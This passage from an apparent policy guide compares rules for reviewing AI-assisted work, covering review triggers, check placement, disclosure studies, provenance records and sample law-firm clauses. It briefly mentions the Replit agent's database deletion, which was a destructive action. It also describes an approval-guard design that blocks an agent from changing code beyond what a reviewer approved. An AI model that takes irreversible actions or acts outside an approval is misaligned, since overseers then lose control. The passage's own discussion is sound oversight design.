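Severity of harm is the best trigger when reviewers are short of time, since a fatal dose deserves more attention than a wrong page number. It also remains useful when every tool contains AI. Reversibility matters separately, because a firm can correct a draft the next day but can't undo a missed deadline. Harm is hard to predict, however, as with the police summary that a supervisor later relied on.

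The FDA's test for advice software depends partly on whether a doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation. The argument for using this as a trigger is that a duty to review achieves little if the reviewer has no time and no source to consult. A rule can let people rely on AI work they can verify in minutes and require a second, independent analysis of the rest. If this were the only trigger, though, it would draw attention to the errors that are easiest to find.

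Influence on a decision is the trigger that best protects the people subject to it. It can cover a credit score or a ranking of job applicants, which a rule covering only final decisions would miss. But influence is hard to prove. For example, a witness who reads 50 emails that AI selected can't say what they would have remembered without reading them.

Making a named person responsible is the simplest option, because nobody has to prove that AI was involved. It also prevents people from blaming the tool. This works well for professionals who already risk losing their license. By itself it doesn't make errors easier to find, and as Ben Green warns, the blame may fall on someone who had no real chance of finding them.

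| Trigger | Accuracy | Burden | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Good if most errors enter at the covered stages | Low | Weak unless drafts or logs survive |
| Type of output | Good for false statements, poor for omissions | Moderate, since it covers human work too | Good, since anyone can inspect the product |
| Severity and reversibility | Good for the worst errors | Low if few outputs can do serious harm | Good where software can block an action |
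| Ease of checking | Good for avoiding empty reviews | Depends on how much work is hard to check | Moderate, since planted errors can show whether reviewers succeed |
| Influence on a decision | Good for early errors that affect people | High, since someone must assess each tool | Weak |
| Named person | Little effect by itself | Low | Good after something goes wrong |

A hospital could use severity to choose which prescriptions to check, require checks of doses and allergies, and name the pharmacist who does them. Aviation already uses both a programming tool's role and the harm a failure could do as triggers.

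### Rules that protect authorship

Some rules about AI would make sense even if AI never made a mistake. A court wants a witness's own words because the other side will question the witness about them. If AI has polished the statement, every detail may be true, but the judge can no longer tell where the witness hesitated or which phrases the witness would never have used.

A rule-writer can tell these rules from rules about accuracy by imagining that the AI's output is perfect and asking whether anyone could still reasonably complain. Nobody could complain about a perfectly formatted citation, but parents could complain if a chatbot decided their custody dispute, even if a careful judge would have reached the same result. The law gives that decision to a judge who has heard the parents and has to answer for it.

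The stage that needs protection differs from case to case. It is the wording for a witness but the decision for a judge, since judges have long let clerks draft their opinions. If a draft is written before the judge has decided, though, the judge may adopt its decision as well as its words. A court could therefore require judges to write down the outcome and their main reasons before they open a drafting tool.

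One objection is that arguments about legitimacy can protect a profession's income more than they benefit the public. A rule-writer can guard against this by naming the person who would be wronged even if the AI's output were perfect. If there is no such person, the rule should be judged on accuracy alone. Surveys can show what people expect, which affects their trust, but not whether the expectation is justified. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of researchers rejected having AI write an initial peer review, while 57% accepted its help for a human reviewer, such as answering questions about the manuscript.

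Protecting a human decision can also reduce accuracy. Suppose officials get 8% of benefit claims wrong and an AI system would get 5% wrong. Leaving the decisions to officials means 30 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. An agency may have good reasons to accept that, but it should say so. It could correct some of these errors by having AI look for mistakes after the official has decided.

Rules about authorship are harder to enforce than rules about accuracy, because a text can break them without containing any error for a reviewer to find. Only a recording, an early draft or a log can show that AI reworded a witness's account. An authorship rule should also specify which of these records people must keep.

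### Where to put the checks

Food producers decide where to put checks by looking for critical control points. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Good Hygiene Practices (GHP) and HACCP Toolbox for Food Safety* (2023) defines one as a step where control is possible and essential for preventing a hazard, eliminating it or reducing it to an acceptable level.

FAO suggests a decision tree for finding these points. For each serious hazard at each step, the producer asks whether ordinary hygiene is enough, whether any control is available at that step, and whether a later step will deal with the hazard. If a later step will, the control point belongs there. Cooking kills salmonella in raw chicken, for example, so a factory controls the cooking temperature, but it also needs a metal detector because cooking doesn't remove metal. If no step can control a hazard, the producer has to change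 the process or the product.

A law firm can ask the same question about its errors.

| Error | Will a later step remove it? | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Research produces an invented case | Yes, if someone opens every cited source before filing | The end check |
| Research misses a binding decision against the client | No | A second search at the research stage |
| A summary leaves out a damaging passage | Only if someone later reads the full judgment | The handover from summary to draft |

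The comparison with food fails if the later check is weak. Proper cooking kills nearly all the bacteria, and producers have to show that it does. A reader who finds 30% of research errors gives far less protection, so a firm should measure what share of errors its final check catches before using that check as a reason to exempt research. Food producers also set a measurable or observable limit, such as a temperature. For a brief, the equivalent could be a rule that the reviewer must open every cited source, because a colleague can confirm that but can't confirm that a review was "careful".

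Engineers often use another method, failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways each step could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the engineers start with the highest. The list is useful because it makes people think about detection before anything goes wrong. Multiplying the scores causes problems, as some invented scores for a law firm show.

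| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation slip | 2 | 9 | 4 | 72 |
| Invented case | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |
| Missed court deadline | 10 | 1 | 7 | 70 |

The punctuation slip ties with the invented case and ranks above a missed deadline that could end the client's claim. The scores only put failures in order, but multiplying them treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a 4. Small disagreements also have large effects. If a colleague rates the frequency of missed deadlines 2 instead of 1, the product doubles to 140. Only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, so a difference between two products may mean very little.

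In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product of the scores with a table that gives most weight to severity. A law firm can similarly deal with the most severe failures first and use the scores only to rank the rest. Where it has measured real rates, it should instead use the formula for surviving errors, because rates, unlike scores, can properly be multiplied.

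### What an hour of review achieves

The best place for a check also depends on how long the check takes. In the earlier example, 100 documents contained 12 errors, of which a research check removed 4.5 and an end check 5.2. If the research check takes 10 minutes per document, it takes 16.7 hours for the whole batch and removes 0.27 errors per hour. If the end check takes 30 minutes per document, it takes 50 hours and removes 0.10 errors per hour.

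An office with only 17 hours available should therefore choose the research check. An office with 67 hours can do both, which removes 8.35 errors. Adding the end check removes only 3.85 more errors than the research check alone, or 0.08 per extra hour, because the two checks catch some of the same errors.

The severity of errors can reverse this choice. The next table shows the harm prevented per hour if an ordinary error does one unit of harm and an error in the final decision does more. It also includes the decision-only check described earlier, which takes 10 minutes per document.

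| Harm of a decision error | Research check | End check | Decision check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as any other error | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 times as much | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 20 times as much | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.96 |

The end check becomes better than the research check when a decision error does about 11 times as much harm as any other error. The decision check does so at less than six times. A rule that covers only decisions can therefore be right for a hospital or a benefits office, even though it leaves nearly all the errors in place. The rule-writer has to be able to defend the estimate of harm.

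### Drafting the rule step by step

1. Map the work. List each stage, who or what does it, what they receive and what they pass on. Then follow two or three real documents through the office, as food producers walk the factory floor to confirm their charts. People may leave unofficial steps off the map, such as pasting a paragraph into a chatbot, unless the manager promises not to punish them for mentioning it.

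2. Estimate entry rates from past mistakes and catch rates from planted errors, with a low and a high value for each.

3. Place the checks. For each serious error, ask whether a later step reliably removes it. Then compare the options by harm prevented per hour, and keep the one that does best across most of the estimates.

4. Assign a person to each check. That person needs the sources, enough time and the authority to stop the work. Someone else should test the check from time to time, because people are poor judges of their own catch rate.

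5. Define the record. Specify what the reviewer must write down, who can see it and how long the office keeps it.

6. Test the wording on hard cases. Give the draft to several colleagues separately and ask whether the duty applies when a chatbot tightens a paragraph, when a word processor finishes a sentence, or when a colleague sends an outline without explaining where it came from. If they disagree, the wording needs more work.

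7. Set a review date, and name the events that would bring it forward, such as a new model. The rule should also state in advance what would justify less checking, as in the example of AI-issued acne prescriptions.

### How rules fail in use

An exemption for editing gives people a reason to describe drafting as editing, and they can do so without lying. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes an author who developed an argument in long exchanges with a chatbot and later rewrote all the prose. Such an author can look back on the AI's part as temporary help that is no longer present in the text. The paper calls a related habit "strategic vagueness", satisfying a disclosure rule with words that could cover almost anything.

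Disclosures at the ICLR conference fit this description. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 12,577 statements from the 2026 submissions and found that 96.5% reported using AI for editing, 16.1% for work on code and 2.1% for generating synthetic data. Many authors may have used AI mainly for editing. But 95 unrelated submissions contained exactly the same statement, which declared that AI had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, so a reader learns very little from it about any one paper.

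More specific questions may help. For 2027, ICLR made the section compulsory and listed tasks that authors should mention. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) sampled 159 of the new statements and found that 98 reported more than help with text and similar tasks. AI use also grew in the meantime, so the new form may not explain the whole change. Some statements were still vague. "Assist with writing this paper", for instance, could mean correcting the grammar or producing the argument.

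Mohapatra and Pruthi propose sorting tasks into mandatory, recommended and optional disclosure, based on a survey of 109 computer scientists. Clear categories would leave less room for relabelling tasks. But the survey measured what researchers want to know, not where errors enter the work. Finding relevant literature and formatting references both fell into the optional category, although AI can invent a source during the search and garble a real one while formatting it. A journal could use these categories for disclosure as long as it still checks every reference.

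A rule that lists only tasks leaves out how closely a person supervised the AI, which also mattered to the respondents. On a five-point scale, their rating of the need for disclosure rose by about half a point when human involvement was low and fell by nearly as much when it was high.

A rule triggered by any use of AI covers too much once AI is part of every word processor, search engine and email program, because nearly every document then carries a declaration. The rule-writer can exempt narrow functions, such as spelling correction, or drop AI use as a trigger.

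Agents cause a different problem, because one instruction can set off research, analysis, drafting and filing with no handover where someone could check the work. An office can restore a handover by making the agent stop and list its sources before it drafts. The office can also require a check just before any irreversible action.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes software for that last check. A separate program holds the password or key needed to act, which the agent never has. The program acts only if it finds a record of an approval that matches the exact document, the rules in force and the steps the agent took. If a reviewer approves a change to some code and the agent then alters one more line, the program refuses to add the changed code because the approval was for a different version.

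The researchers tested the design by reconstructing 271,035 past cases from code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that keeping the records is feasible, but not that offices would make fewer errors, since the study didn't compare the design with an approval system in actual use. The design also doesn't show whether the reviewer read anything, and it fails if the agent can get the key some other way. It would still have helped in the case of the Replit database deletion.

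### Honest disclosers and lost trust

Disclosure rules can also reduce trust in the people who follow them. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. People who disclosed using AI lost trust each time. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Adding that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the work, didn't prevent the loss. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

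Whether disclosure or silence preserves more trust then depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 30. Staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 53%. In scientific publishing the chance is probably far below that, which may help explain why He and Bu found so few disclosures.

The penalty isn't universal, however. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated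 engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the AI label, which would hide a real penalty. Schilke and Reimann also found a loss of trust among people who often used AI, so familiarity may not remove that loss everywhere. The engineers did rate the same code lower when it was labelled as a junior colleague's. An office that gives reviewers a record of who did what might therefore leave out the author's rank.

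AI reviewers can penalize disclosure too. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six AI systems rate the versions. No system gave significantly different ratings when the statement reported help with writing, code or research. When it reported that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, three of the six gave significantly lower ratings. In a simulated conference where one of those three systems chose the papers, disclosing the agent's work caused 8 to 18 of every 100 accepted papers to be rejected, beyond those that a repeat review would have rejected anyway. The researchers tested only one wording for each level of AI use, so part of the effect may come from the wording. Still, an author who knew this would have a reason to write "assisted" instead of "planned and ran".

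A rule-writer can reduce the penalty by separating the people who need the information from the people who judge the author. A journal could send the statement to whoever checks the data and hide it from the reviewers who rate the paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding at least the statements about language help during review, since these may reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker. Asking everyone for a statement also helps, because then nobody stands out by making one.

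People may be more willing to explain what they did than to accept a label. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents who were cautiously open to disclosure generally preferred to describe the process, and often feared that they would lose credit for their own work if it carried a simple label. A short description is also more useful to a reviewer if it names the task.

### Provenance records

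A provenance record can help with several of these failures because it gives someone evidence besides the author's label. A useful entry takes only a few lines: "June 3. Chatbot listed 12 cases on time limits. R. Shah opened all 12, removed 2 that don't exist, searched separately and added 1 against us." The partner who signs the brief learns where the cases came from and what Shah compared them with. After a hundred entries, the firm also has a good estimate of how often its research tool invents cases.

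Federal prosecutors in the United States now have a reason to ask for such records. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for them on evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche's memo directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and of what the AI did. The suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside suppliers.

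Under the memo, prosecutors are to look at what the company allowed the AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls suited the risks. These questions don't depend on the stage of work. If an agent changed a supplier's contract overnight, prosecutors would ask the same questions whether the mistake began in its research or in its final email.

The memo also mentions zero data retention, which means the AI supplier doesn't store what users type or what the model answers. Robinson reports that prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A law firm may have a good reason to choose it, since its prompts can contain clients' secrets. The firm could protect those secrets and still keep evidence by saving the important exchanges on its own system.

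The guidance does not require companies to keep records. It "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible program even if it failed to prevent misconduct. This gives companies that expect an investigation a strong incentive to keep records, but it gives little incentive to small firms that have never thought about being investigated.

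US federal agencies have a legal duty to keep records, but AI use alone doesn't trigger it. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reported in August on the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, the duty depends on how the agency uses the material, for instance whether officials rely on it in a decision or circulate it to others. Whether an employee uses AI for research, summarizing, drafting or revising makes no difference in itself. Material that an employee keeps only for "personal convenience" is generally exempt.

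Basing the duty on reliance is sensible, because an early summary can matter more than a late draft. But the guidance has a gap when nobody saves the AI's answer. Suppose an official asks a chatbot for three ways to cut a program, reads the answer without saving it, and recommends one of the options in a memo typed by hand. The official relied on the answer, but prompts are likely to be records only if someone has saved them in an agency system. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that fail to create such records effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. An agency could close the gap by requiring officials to save any AI answer they rely on.

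Keeping records also takes time. If each note takes two minutes and each of 100 documents needs four notes, writing them takes more than 13 hours, nearly as long as the research check in the earlier example. Automatic logs take less staff time, but they don't show what a person compared the output with. An office can let software log everything and ask people to write notes only where they make a check.

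### Two clauses for one law firm

A law firm might write its rule in either of two ways. A stage-based clause could read:

> No one may use AI to write or reword a witness's account. If AI drafts any part of another court document, the lawyer who signs it must compare that part with its sources before filing. Using AI for research, summarizing, editing or formatting creates no duty to check.

An output-based clause could read:

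> Before the firm files any court document, the lawyer who signs it must open every source it cites and confirm that the source exists, that each quotation matches, and that the source supports the point made.

Three cases show how they differ.

| Case | Under the stage-based clause | Under the output-based clause |
|---|---|---|
| A trainee gets a fictitious case from a chatbot and writes the argument by hand | Nobody has to check, so the case can reach the court | The lawyer looks for the case and can't find it |
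| AI rewords a witness's account without changing any facts | Someone has broken the rule, though the firm may never find out | The statement passes |
| An agent researches and drafts a whole motion but misses a binding decision against the client | The lawyer checks the draft and finds every citation sound | The lawyer opens every source and finds every citation sound |

The output-based clause handles the fictitious case better, but it takes more time. If AI drafted 40 of the firm's 100 documents and each check takes half an hour, the stage-based clause requires at most 20 hours of checking and the output-based clause requires 50. The extra 30 hours also cover mistakes that people made without AI.

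The witness statement needs the ban, and the word "reword" matters because without it someone could call the change editing. Neither clause helps with the missing decision, which requires a search that starts afresh. A better rule would therefore combine parts of both clauses and add that search:

> Before the firm files any court document, the lawyer who signs it must open every source it cites and confirm that the source exists, that each quotation matches, and that the source supports the point made. If the document argues a point of law, someone who has not seen the earlier search results must look for binding decisions against the client's position. No one may use AI to write or reword a witness's account, and the firm must keep the recording or first notes of each interview. The managing partner must review this rule within 12 months, or sooner if the firm changes its AI tools.

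The second search could double the time a short motion takes, so the firm might limit it to points that could decide the case. The rule also doesn't cover the 50 emails that AI selected for a witness, so the firm would need a separate record of how it prepared the witness.
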